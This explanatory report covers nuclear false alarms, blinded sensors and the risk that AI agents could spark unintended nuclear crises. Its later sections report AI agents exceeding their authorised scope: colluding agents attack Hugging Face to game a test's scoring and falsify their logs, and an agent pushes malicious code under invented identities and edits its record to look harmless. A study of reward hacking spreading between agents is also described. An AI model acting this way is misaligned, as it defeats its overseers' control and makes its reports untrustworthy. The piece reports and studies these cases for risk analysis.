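| 1 in 100,000 | One sensor | About 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Two independent sensors | About 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Two sensors with a possible shared cause | About 9% |
| 1 in 100 (crisis) | One sensor | About 91% |

The sensors are equally accurate in every row, so the differences come from whether the alarms are independent and what leaders believed beforehand. A shared cause that arises only once in 10,000 occasions removes most of the benefit of a second sensor. In a crisis, one alarm is as convincing as two independent alarms in peacetime.

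In November 1979, four command centres saw the same false attack, but all their screens displayed output from NORAD's computers, so together they provided only one piece of evidence. Dual phenomenology, which checks a warning against two different types of sensor, reduces this problem, but the data from the two sensors must also stay separate until they reach the people who compare them.

The crisis figure is reliable only if the belief behind it is sound. If bad intelligence leads leaders to put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100, they will find a single alarm convincing when they should doubt it. Anyone who tampered with intelligence reports could therefore make a later false warning more believable without touching the warning system.

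### AI and trust in the warning

Armed forces could use AI to reduce false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Other tools could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect when a sensor is behaving abnormally. This last tool might have helped in 1980 if it had also checked the communications equipment.

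In the invented example, cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 would raise the probability that a single peacetime alarm is real from about 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. Adding a second independent sensor would raise it far more, but AI could undo some of that benefit. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to develop technology that combines data from satellites, radars and other sources. If commanders saw only the combined result, a single software error could make two sensors appear to agree.

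Officers would also need a way to question the result. In June 1980, they could telephone NORAD and ask what the sensors showed. Podvig asks what would have happened if the display had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI program instead of a row of numbers. Officers who called NORAD might still not have learned whether the warning was real if nobody there knew how the program had reached its conclusion.

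An AI program may also lack the political context that the example depends on. Agahi points out that detecting a launch is a different task from judging whether it is a threat. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says the difference between peacetime and crisis data is a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. Nuclear crises are rare, so a program would have few real examples to learn from. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says nobody knows whether AI would have reached Petrov's conclusion in 1983. Designers could tell a program to doubt an attack with only five missiles, but they would find it harder to prepare it for a false alarm that nobody had imagined.

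The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin think that more accurate information would not be enough to remove the danger. They argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that AI could contribute to a nuclear war by giving leaders more information than they can absorb, even if people make every decision. In one of their examples, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, but a worried official misreads this as a possible preparation for something worse.

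They support their argument with a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about an imaginary war with Iran. Support was 31.6 per cent among people offered a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 27.6 per cent among those offered one that would kill 2 million. When people later saw both options together, support for the larger strike fell to 5.1 per cent, but total support for a nuclear strike rose to 40 per cent. The survey stated the casualty figures throughout, so better information would not have corrected these judgements.

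The experiment is only indirect evidence about missile warnings. Members of the public were asked whether to use nuclear weapons to end a war, whereas a president facing a warning has to decide whether an attack is real. But the experiment does support Slovic and Lin's broader point that how a screen or briefing presents the options can change a decision even when every fact is correct.

A 2026 case shows how AI can distort the context instead. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and AI had helped to produce it, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). American forces planned to intercept the ship, but officials discovered the error shortly before the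 operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026).

*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) overstates the danger of the incident it describes. No missile warning was involved, and boarding a ship would not necessarily have led to war. But if American forces had boarded it and a false missile warning had arrived during the resulting dispute, leaders would have been readier to believe the warning.

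### When leaders doubt a true warning

Fear of tampering can also make leaders disbelieve a real attack. Hart and Goldwater raised this possibility in 1980, after a faulty chip alone had produced false warning data. They asked whether officers who had handled that data well could also have handled a real attack that began with false data. In such an attack, the officers might have spent the few available minutes looking for a fault.

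Repeated false alarms can also make people complacent about warnings. After the 1979 alert, the State Department adviser Marshall Shulman wrote that such alarms were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". Decades later, GAO described operators who ignored a genuine intrusion alert because the warning was always red.

In the example's crisis, where the chance of an attack was already 1 in 100, alarms from two independent sensors would leave almost no doubt that an attack was under way. But if leaders also see a 1 in 100 chance that somebody has tampered with both sensors, the chance that the attack is real falls to about 50 per cent. Leaders have most reason to fear tampering in a crisis, when they also most need to know whether a warning is true.

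Doubt about warning systems can be healthy. In 1979 William Odom, a White House military aide, argued against quickly launching land-based missiles on an electronic warning because the warning systems were "just not good enough", according to a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019). A leader who took that advice would wait for better evidence, so a spoofed warning would probably fail. But if the attack were real, bombers might still be on the ground and the president still in the capital when the first warheads landed. A rival who expected such hesitation might also think a surprise attack was more likely to succeed.

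Suspicion does more harm when it extends to evidence that no attack is under way. Officers ended the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 because they trusted sensors that showed no missiles. In the example, if one sensor gives an alarm and the other stays silent, the chance of an attack is about 1 in 10,000 in peacetime and 9 per cent in the crisis. But if leaders suspect that an intruder has disabled or altered the silent sensor, they may ignore it and consider only the alarm, which in the crisis raises the apparent chance of an attack back to 91 per cent. This could happen even if the intruder had only been spying and the silent sensor was working properly.

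## How could lost communications or blinded sensors lead towards nuclear war?

A leader who loses contact with nuclear forces, or with the sensors that detect attacks, may think an enemy has begun a disarming strike, an attempt to destroy those forces before they can fire. The leader might then use nuclear weapons early, or prepare them in a way that alarms the other side. No loss of contact has led to a launch. A loose circuit card caused the best-documented loss, in Wyoming in October 2010.

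### Fifty missiles out of contact

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base lost contact for about 45 minutes with 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force. The crews' computers normally give constant updates on each missile. That night, an officer told a colonel, "Nobody could see nothing", according to VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong*, which draws on transcripts of the base's phone calls. The crews also could not have stopped an unauthorised launch attempt during the outage.

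Five launch centres share control of the squadron's missiles and regularly send each missile a query about its condition. The queries had fallen out of sync and blocked one another, an Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Crews got around the problem by switching control of all 50 missiles to one centre. Investigators found that a new circuit card, which a maintenance worker had installed about ten hours earlier, had slipped a sixteenth of an inch out of place. Similar faults had cut off whole squadrons twice in 1998.

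Security teams spent several hours physically inspecting all 50 launch sites and found nothing wrong. According to *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010), officials said that back-up systems had kept working and that an airborne launch centre could have taken over in a real emergency. Accounts of the alarms conflict. An Air Force spokesman said crews could still monitor the missiles' security. But *Out of Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) quotes people briefed on the outage, who told *The Atlantic* that the intrusion alarms were offline, as were the alarms that detect someone separating a warhead from its missile.

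The Air Force said the missiles' wartime capability "was never affected". Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, disagreed. In NBC News' *Glitch disrupts Air Force nuke communications*, he said the missiles were "not launchable" during the 45-minute outage because the ground computers could not fire them and the airborne back-up was out of position. If the president had ordered an attack during that time, the military would have had to carry it out without them.

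The Federation of American Scientists' *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs* argues that the outage made no difference to national security, since the missiles carried only about 3 per cent of the warheads by its count. John Noonan, another former launch officer, called it "a big deal". In 300 shifts of 24 hours, he had seen crews lose contact with a single missile three or four times, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Both views are reasonable, because the United States could still have retaliated with its other forces, but one small part had cut off contact with a whole squadron.

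Blair worried more that the crews could not tell whether an enemy was trying to launch the missiles, as he wrote in an article that Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted as *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017). The Air Force maintained that there was never any danger of an unauthorised launch. Robert Morris, a retired colonel who helped write the classified follow-up review, contradicted Blair's account of its findings and told VICE News that "everything came back clean".

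Nobody had to make a decision based on the silence that night, because the country was at peace, no warning sensor showed an attack, and the Air Force had hours to inspect the silos. In a crisis, officers might have only minutes to explain the same blank screens.

### From silence to use-or-lose pressure

Lost communications caused an alert on 24 November 1961. Strategic Air Command lost contact with the warning radar at Thule in Greenland, then found that its lines to NORAD were dead too. A Soviet attack would have explained both failures, so the command told bomber crews to prepare for take-off. The alert ended when the crew of an American bomber near Thule reported that the base was still there. The supposedly separate lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where equipment had failed. Eric Schlosser describes the incident in his 2013 history *Command and Control*.

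The officers' suspicion was reasonable. A country trying to disarm a nuclear rival would have good reason to cut the rival's communications first, because forces that receive their orders late, or not at all, can retaliate only piecemeal. Bracken (2020), in *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, recalls that many American war games in the Cold War opened with a Soviet strike on Washington and nuclear explosions high over Nebraska to knock out power and telephones.

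A leader whose communication links fail has to consider that missiles may follow within minutes. This creates pressure to launch nuclear weapons before an attack destroys them, even if the links failed for an innocent reason.

Launching all its nuclear weapons is the least likely response for a state in this position. The nuclear policy scholar James Acton writes in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) that such a state would be more likely to use a few weapons to frighten its opponent into backing down. It might also stop short of nuclear use and issue threats, or move its mobile missiles out of their bases to make them harder to hit.

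Even these precautions can alarm the other side. *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes how this might happen in a conventional war between the United States and Russia. If American forces attacked Russia's warning satellites, Moscow might begin the launch sequence for its land-based missiles, so that it could fire quickly if its radars then failed or detected a nuclear attack. Washington might see the preparations and conclude that Russia meant to strike first.

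China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and most Chinese analysts trust the pledge more than foreign officials do. But China might still disperse its mobile missiles if it feared they would be destroyed, and the United States could mistake this for preparation to launch them. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, adds that China seems to be considering launching its weapons while under attack, probably as a temporary measure in a crisis. Doing so would make China more dependent on its warning sensors, and so more alarmed if it lost them.

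An intrusion can be harder to rule out than a missile attack. A false missile warning is disproved when no missiles arrive, but an intrusion might stay hidden until the government tries to send an order. Acton therefore thinks that a state could convince itself it was under attack simply because it thought its opponent was highly skilled. Operators might also prefer to blame a failure on an intruder rather than on themselves.

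The attacks of 11 September 2001 disrupted American command, though the hijackers were not trying to. After aircraft hit the World Trade Center, the Pentagon's command centre set up an emergency conference call. According to Bracken, it took 14 minutes to add someone from the Federal Aviation Administration, who knew nothing about the emergency procedures and could not reach colleagues who did. A missile launched from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in about the same time.

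President Bush was in the air and at times out of contact with the Pentagon. He was also about to land at a base in Louisiana where crews were to load bombers with live nuclear warheads for a long-planned exercise. Bracken thinks Russian intelligence probably noticed the activity but could not have known that it had two unrelated causes.

Bracken also writes that President Putin sought reassurance about the raised American alert level, and that the White House could not reach Bush to respond. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, has given a calmer account. She says she took Putin's call herself and he told her that Russia had cancelled a military exercise. Russia and the United States were on good terms at the time. Leaders in a confrontation might have been slower to call and less willing to believe the answer, even with a hotline between their capitals.

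### Acton's two further mechanisms

The United States faces the least pressure to use its weapons before losing them, since it has little reason today to fear that Russia or China could disarm it. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) argues that attacks on American warning and communications systems could still cause escalation in two other ways, both of which depend on entanglement between nuclear and conventional systems.

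One way blinded sensors could lead towards nuclear war is what Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". Suppose Russia and the United States are fighting a conventional war in Europe, and American missile defences are shooting down many of Russia's non-nuclear missiles. The defences rely on early-warning satellites, so Russia attacks the satellites to help its missiles get through. But the United States also uses those satellites to detect nuclear attacks and to guide the defences that protect its own territory against small ones. It may conclude that Russia blinded it to prepare for a nuclear strike. As Acton puts it in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, "it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war".

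The United States might then threaten to use nuclear weapons, or it might attack the Russian weapons that endangered its remaining satellites. If those weapons were deep inside Russia, American forces would be striking further into the country than before. Russia, which thought it had taken a limited step to avoid losing a conventional war, might see this as a major escalation.

The other mechanism is the "damage-limitation window". Damage limitation means reducing the harm a country would suffer in a nuclear war, mainly by destroying enemy nuclear weapons before they can be fired and intercepting some of the rest. This requires very good sensors and communications, especially for finding mobile missiles.

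Suppose that China, in a conventional war with the United States, starts disabling the satellites that American forces use to find targets and pass on orders. The United States worries that if the war later turned nuclear, it would no longer be able to find China's missiles. Some advisers might then want to strike those missiles while the sensors still worked, even though nobody believed that a Chinese nuclear attack was coming.

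Acton acknowledges that the United States could not take away Russia's or China's ability to retaliate, and later added a preface to the article to make this clear. But the American military plans for damage limitation anyway, and political leaders may not know how badly it would probably work, so they can feel pressure to save a capability that mostly does not exist.

Elbridge Colby, the senior Pentagon official leading a review of nuclear strategy, wants to put less emphasis on damage limitation without necessarily abandoning it, according to an NBC News report summarised in the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). The association, an advocacy group, wants the Pentagon to abandon it altogether, because Russia or China might fire sooner in a crisis if they thought American missiles were aimed at their own. If the Pentagon dropped damage limitation,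 the damage-limitation window would be a much weaker reason to escalate. The risk of misinterpreted warning would remain, because it depends only on what an attack on the satellites appears to mean.

The two mechanisms are arguments about how leaders would reason, and no war between nuclear powers has tested them. The arguments are strongest for physical attacks on satellites, where the loss is obvious and sudden. An intrusion might do less damage but would leave more doubt about the attacker's intent, especially since the victim could mistake spying for sabotage.

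### The nuclear threat behind the warning network

The United States has at times tried to deter such attacks with an explicit nuclear threat. The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review reserved the use of nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances", which could include significant non-nuclear attacks on nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal* quotes the passage.

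*Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review* (Acton, 2018) examines the US threat to consider using nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command-and-control systems. As far as Acton knew, no earlier administration had made this threat openly. He accepts that it would make sense if the systems had only nuclear uses, because an enemy would then have little reason to attack them except to prepare a nuclear strike. But many also serve conventional forces, so an enemy could have other reasons to attack them. An attack on a satellite would almost certainly kill nobody, whereas a nuclear response could start a war that killed tens or hundreds of millions.

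Acton therefore expected Russia and China to doubt the threat and perhaps attack anyway. The president would then have to carry out the threat or back down, which would make other American nuclear threats less believable. This objection is serious, but even a small chance of nuclear retaliation might persuade a rival to leave the satellites alone, particularly early in a war.

The Biden administration used more general language. According to the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), nuclear weapons were needed to deter nuclear attack and "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". That description could easily cover a severe attack on warning or command systems, though it does not single them out. It is much less clear whether it would cover an intrusion that disabled one ground station for an hour.

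The 2022 review is the most recent formal one, because the current administration conducted a less formal strategy review instead. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, confirmed in August 2026 that declaratory policy would not change. Declaratory policy is the public statement of when the United States might use nuclear weapons. The general wording of 2022 therefore presumably still applies, and the United States still keeps open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, but a rival cannot know in advance which ones.

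### Why a temporary loss of control can still be dangerous

Acton argues that a cyberattack would probably only pause a state's nuclear forces, because the state could eventually find another way to send its orders. Some states may have prepared one in advance. But even a delay could help an attacker by giving it more time to destroy weapons on the ground. The missiles that survived might also arrive a few at a time, which would make them easier to intercept. Nobody can be sure how well this would work, but a government that thinks a rival might try it has a reason to ensure that its forces can fire without hearing from its leaders.

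States can prepare for lost communications by authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under agreed conditions if they lose contact with the national leadership. Blair (2014), drawing on declassified documents that Schlosser obtained, writes that successive American presidents gave such authority to senior and even mid-ranking generals and admirals during the Cold War. Soviet leaders rejected delegation as foreign to their centralised system. Instead, they built deep command bunkers and a "dead hand" apparatus that, in Blair's description, automated retaliation.

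Delegating launch authority makes it less useful to cut off a president, which may discourage an attack, but it also makes a local fault more dangerous. An officer who loses contact because of a broken cable might believe that the capital has been destroyed and that the conditions for firing have been met. Acton argues that fear of cyberattack could lead to an especially risky form of delegation, because the people able to pass on a launch order without electronic communications are often lower-ranking officers, and there are many of them. Any of them could misjudge the situation or disobey.

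A government might also remove permissive action links, the electronic locks that stop anyone from using a weapon without the right code, if it feared that a hacker could use them to block an authorised launch. Without the locks, the weapon would be more likely to work when ordered, but thieves or rogue officers could use it more easily.

Acton says that worried states could remove locks, but gives no example of a state that has done so. The idea is more plausible because the United States accepted a similar trade-off when it delegated authority to use nuclear weapons, fearing that a Soviet strike would cut off the president.

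Governments can make both changes in peacetime. Well-publicised successes by AI agents could push them to do so even if no agent ever enters a nuclear network, because the decision depends on what a government thinks its rivals can do. A military that loosens its controls for this reason would be more vulnerable to ordinary faults like the one in Wyoming.

### Viasat and the Russian radars

About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, a cyberattack cut off users of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat and used by the Ukrainian armed forces. Viasat said that several thousand users in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their connections. In Germany, the operator of about 5,800 wind turbines could no longer monitor or control them remotely, although the turbines kept turning.

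The attack shows how widely the effects of disabling a shared communications network can spread. Most of the users it cut off were outside the country at war, and many lived in NATO states, but NATO did not treat it as an armed attack. On 10 May the European Union, the United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia, but they did little about the hacking itself beyond condemning it.

There were good reasons for restraint. The attack killed nobody, the company could replace the damaged modems, and no nuclear force is known to have lost contact with its leaders. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to respond with. NATO governments were occupied with the invasion and wanted to avoid a direct war with Russia. They didn't name the attacker until nearly eleven weeks after the attack, so nobody had to decide on a response while the cause was still unknown.

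Two years later, in late May 2024, Ukraine used drones rather than software to hit a nuclear early-warning radar station at Armavir in southern Russia. A few days later, it reportedly attacked another near Orsk, close to the border with Kazakhstan. Satellite images showed damage at Armavir, but the effect at Orsk was less clear.

The strikes came close to meeting a condition for nuclear use in Russia's public 2020 doctrine, which reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked critical sites whose loss would undermine Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear forces. American officials raised their concerns with Kyiv, but the two governments, though on the same side, disagreed about whether the radars were a nuclear or a conventional target. An American official told the *Washington Post* that the radars had played no part in the war against Ukraine, while a Ukrainian official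 said Russia was using them to watch Ukrainian drones and missiles.

Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons or any visible nuclear alert. The damage was probably too limited to leave it unable to detect an attack. The Armavir station has two radars, and Russia has others elsewhere as well as warning satellites. Both stations that Ukraine attacked face mainly south, away from the northern routes that American land-based missiles would take. Russian leaders also had little reason to expect a disarming strike to follow, because Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and the United States was trying to stop the attacks. If Podvig is right that Russia still waits for nuclear explosions before it launches, losing part of its warning system would also matter less to it than to a country that planned to launch on warning alone.

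The strikes are evidence against the idea that any attack on a warning sensor will bring a nuclear response, even if the state's doctrine allows one. They are weaker evidence about how a state would respond to a cyber intrusion. Russian officers could inspect the damage at Armavir, and they knew roughly when it had happened and who had done it. If a radar's data had stopped during a direct war with the United States, they would have had to guess what the damage was, when it had happened and who had caused it.

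## Could an AI agent set off a crisis that nobody intended?

An AI agent could plausibly set off an unintended crisis without damaging anything. A government would only have to find it in a sensitive network at a tense moment and misread why it was there. There is no public case of this happening between nuclear powers. The evidence consists of arguments about how governments would react to an intrusion, and of tests in which agents did things their operators had not asked for.

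Acton describes three ways in which a cyber operation could lead a nuclear-armed state to wrongly believe that its rival is attacking its nuclear forces. The state might mistake spying for an attack, malicious software might spread further than its owner intended, or a third party's operation might look like the rival's. In each case, the people behind the operation may consider it fairly harmless. Acton wrote this in 2020, before AI agents could break into networks on their own.

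### Spying that looks like an attack

Nuclear powers have good reasons to spy on each other's forces, including a purely defensive one, which is to detect preparations for an attack. High-resolution satellites cannot watch one place all the time, but an intruder in a rival's command network might be able to follow the rival's forces continuously. A government may accept the risk of such an intrusion if it thinks the rival is unlikely to notice.

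A rival that detects the intrusion may be alarmed even if it is sure the intruder was only spying, because spying could reveal, for example, the locations of mobile missiles, which would help an enemy destroy them before launch. Finding an intruder in its network also proves to a state that some of its defences have failed, whereas it usually cannot tell whether its camouflage has fooled a satellite.

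The rival may also be unable to tell spying from sabotage. Working out what malicious software can do takes time, and in a crisis leaders may have to decide how to respond before experts finish. Even if the experts establish that the software can only copy data, until defenders find and close the opening it came through, its owner could use that opening to install something destructive. Acton thinks Russia or China might conclude that the United States was preparing to stop them from launching. The United States, which is less afraid of being disarmed, might see the spying as a prelude to a nuclear attack.

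An AI agent's purpose would probably be harder to determine than that of traditional malicious software. Experts can eventually learn what traditional malware is for by taking it apart, because its behavior is written into the code. An agent can use the same general skills to read a file or to delete it, and its goal may exist only in instructions stored somewhere else, so experts who examined its tools could learn what it was able to do but not what it was going to do.

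During a crisis, a government might want to assure its rival that an intrusion by its AI agent was only espionage and has ended. That assurance would be unreliable if the government did not know what the agent had done, and an incident in July 2026 suggests that it might not.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit known software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. About 700 of those joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events for the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

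The trouble began with impossible tasks. The test's designers estimate that nobody can exploit 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs in the required way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and came across each other in the process. Within days they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and one agent had given hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

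The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Hundreds of agents attacked the company's servers, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could fool the scoring system. They could already produce the right answers by a shortcut, but they expected the system to check whether they had used the permitted method. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had no such check.

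The agents' instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw in each target. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected the results to be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly took part.

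Hugging Face saw this as an attack on its servers, while the agents were mostly trying to collect information. OpenAI could not have cleared up the confusion at the time because it did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Its records would not have been fully reliable either. The agents had worked on ways to falsify the logs of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the logs that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries. All the false entries they found were small tests meant to fool an automated scorer rather than people. Still, a government that had to explain an intrusion within an hour might not have time to work out which entries were true.

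OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model in this unusual case as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they used AI agents to read most of it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the investigators warn that its summaries may have been too charitable. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of why the attacking agents acted as they did.

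### Software that goes further than its owner meant

A state that has decided never to touch a rival's nuclear networks could still end up inside one. If it attacks a network that serves only conventional forces, its software could spread to a nuclear network because of a design flaw, poor intelligence or a mistake, and the rival might assume the intrusion was deliberate.

Military planners can often estimate the chance that a bomb will miss its target and hit a nearby building. Acton argues that they can estimate the chance that a cyberattack will affect systems beyond its target much less accurately. They would need to know how the target connects to other networks, and they have no good way to check that their information is complete. The risk of unintended effects is particularly high where nuclear and conventional systems are entangled.

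In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warned that autonomous tools for attack or active defence might "stumble into" sensitive parts of a rival's strategic networks during a crisis and cause escalation.

The warning is a single sentence in a long paper, with no example. The term "autonomous systems" there mostly refers to software that follows rules written by people and often fails in situations its designers did not foresee. Today's agents handle unfamiliar situations much better, so they are less likely to enter a network by accident, but they might enter one deliberately because it helps with their task.

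Horowitz and colleagues also distinguish escalation caused by a malfunction or loss of control from escalation caused by a deliberate act that crosses a line the actor did not know about. An agent's intrusion does not fit neatly into either category, because a person decides to send the agent but does not decide on each step it takes.

An agent could be safer in one respect than older malicious software such as computer worms, which copy themselves wherever they can, because it can read what it finds and might recognise a nuclear network and leave. But this depends on the agent stopping when it recognises a boundary, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised one and carried on.

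AISI found similar behaviour on a smaller scale later that month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber test with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to argue for it. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

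AISI had given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task look impossible. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how much it believed it was in a fictional test. This could matter for military use, because a state would probably train its agents on simulated networks. An agent that mistook a rival's network for another exercise would have less reason to hold back.

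The unauthorised actions began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. Three days is quick for ordinary computer security, but a government that had to explain an intrusion during a nuclear alert would need to detect it much sooner.

METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

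### When one agent breaks a rule, do others follow?

An operation against a large military network might use many agents at once, so it matters whether one agent's misconduct spreads to the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

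Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented others from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw one in the team's records also cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Forty-four per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. After three rounds, 30 per cent of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, and 12 per cent were cheating where the honest agents warned the others.

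Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and results varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. In the large networks, the cheating did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Cheating on a programming test is also very different from entering a forbidden network. The more useful finding for a military is that the same model can follow a rule when it works alone and break it when it works in a group, so testing agents one at a time could miss the problem.

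None of the agents in these studies worked for a military, and none is known to have approached a nuclear system. Because many of their tasks were impossible and their operators had removed safety filters, the results can't show how often a military agent would exceed its orders. But a military agent would probably face some of the same conditions. Its operators could not use filters that block hacking, since hacking would be its job, and a well-defended network would regularly leave it with no permitted way to finish its task.

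### An intrusion blamed on the wrong country

During the Cold War, some American strategists feared that China might fire nuclear weapons at the United States or the Soviet Union during a confrontation, hoping that each would blame the other. Acton calls this absurd, since a nuclear war would not have been in China's interests. He finds an unintended version, set off by a cyber operation, much more plausible.

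China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to break into American nuclear networks. If the United States found an intruder there during a confrontation with China, it might not know for some time whether China was responsible. Attribution, or establishing who carried out an operation, becomes more accurate the longer investigators have, but in a crisis leaders might feel they had to assume that the intruder came from the country they were confronting.

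American officials made this mistake in February 1998. As the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, they discovered a break-in to military networks and, in the words of the White House official Richard Clarke, "assumed" that Baghdad was responsible. The intruders were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the mistake was less dangerous than it would have been in a confrontation with Russia or China.

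Acton acknowledges that leaders might respond cautiously if they know they may be wrong about the culprit. But an intrusion could look like the start of an all-out attempt to disarm them, which would put them under more pressure to act than a handful of unexplained missiles would.

AI agents could make attacks harder to attribute by giving more groups the skills to carry them out. The March 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs) suggests that agents could also imitate another country's hackers more easily than people can. According to the report, agents could probably fake superficial clues such as language, but it is less certain that they could fake deeper habits. The report calls the whole idea speculative. The AISI case gives the idea limited support. When somebody publicly challenged the agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and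 considered taking on a new identity, but it did not pretend to be a foreign government.

A third country might also try to start a fight deliberately. Horowitz and colleagues imagine a limited war between two nuclear powers in which a hostile third country takes over one side's autonomous weapon and uses it to attack a new target. The victim would have little time to work out who was really responsible. But the third country would be taking an enormous risk, because both powers might turn on it if they found out.

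### More operations, and less time to explain them

According to the March report, HACCAs are unlikely to make governments more willing to escalate deliberately, because leaders would still fear war and could still talk to each other. The report forecasts a greater risk of inadvertent escalation, partly because there would be more operations against military systems. If agents made such operations cheaper, states would try them more often, and each attempt could affect the wrong system.

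An invented example shows how much the number of operations matters. Suppose each operation against a military network has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a nuclear system by mistake. A state that runs 10 operations a year has about a 1 per cent chance of making at least one mistake. If it runs 500, the chance is about 39 per cent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Even if AI agents made this mistake half as often as human hackers, at 1 in 2,000 operations, the chance over 500 operations would still be about 22 per cent.

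The example assumes that mistakes are independent, but agents running on the same model might share a flaw and could then make the same mistake in several places at once.

The report's other reason is that people understand less about how agents fail than about how ordinary malware fails. Nobody can fully explain why an AI model makes a particular decision, and groups of agents can behave in ways no one planned. A state might therefore overestimate how well it can predict what its agent will do. It might also use an agent it doesn't trust, because no other tool can do the job or because it fears falling behind a rival.

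The danger also depends on what the agent attacks. The report compares three kinds of target by how much chance governments would have to de-escalate.

| Target | What a HACCA adds | Chance to prevent nuclear escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian services, such as banks and hospitals | Worse disruption | Good, because governments would probably have time to act |
| Infrastructure, such as ports and power grids | More physical damage | Little changed, because a state that ordered this would probably be ready for conventional war already |
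| Military systems entangled with nuclear command | More operations, and a greater risk that the effects spread | Worst, because there may be no time to explain |

The ranking is reasonable, but its assessment of infrastructure attacks assumes that a state ordered them. If an agent damaged a power grid without orders, the victim might see the damage as preparation for a war that the other government was not planning.

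A government that found an intruder in its military systems in a quiet year could spend weeks investigating. The worst outcome requires a stray intrusion and a crisis at the same time. The two are more likely to coincide than chance would suggest, because states have most reason to step up their cyber operations against each other when a war seems close.

### A state's agent, a criminal's agent and one that nobody controls

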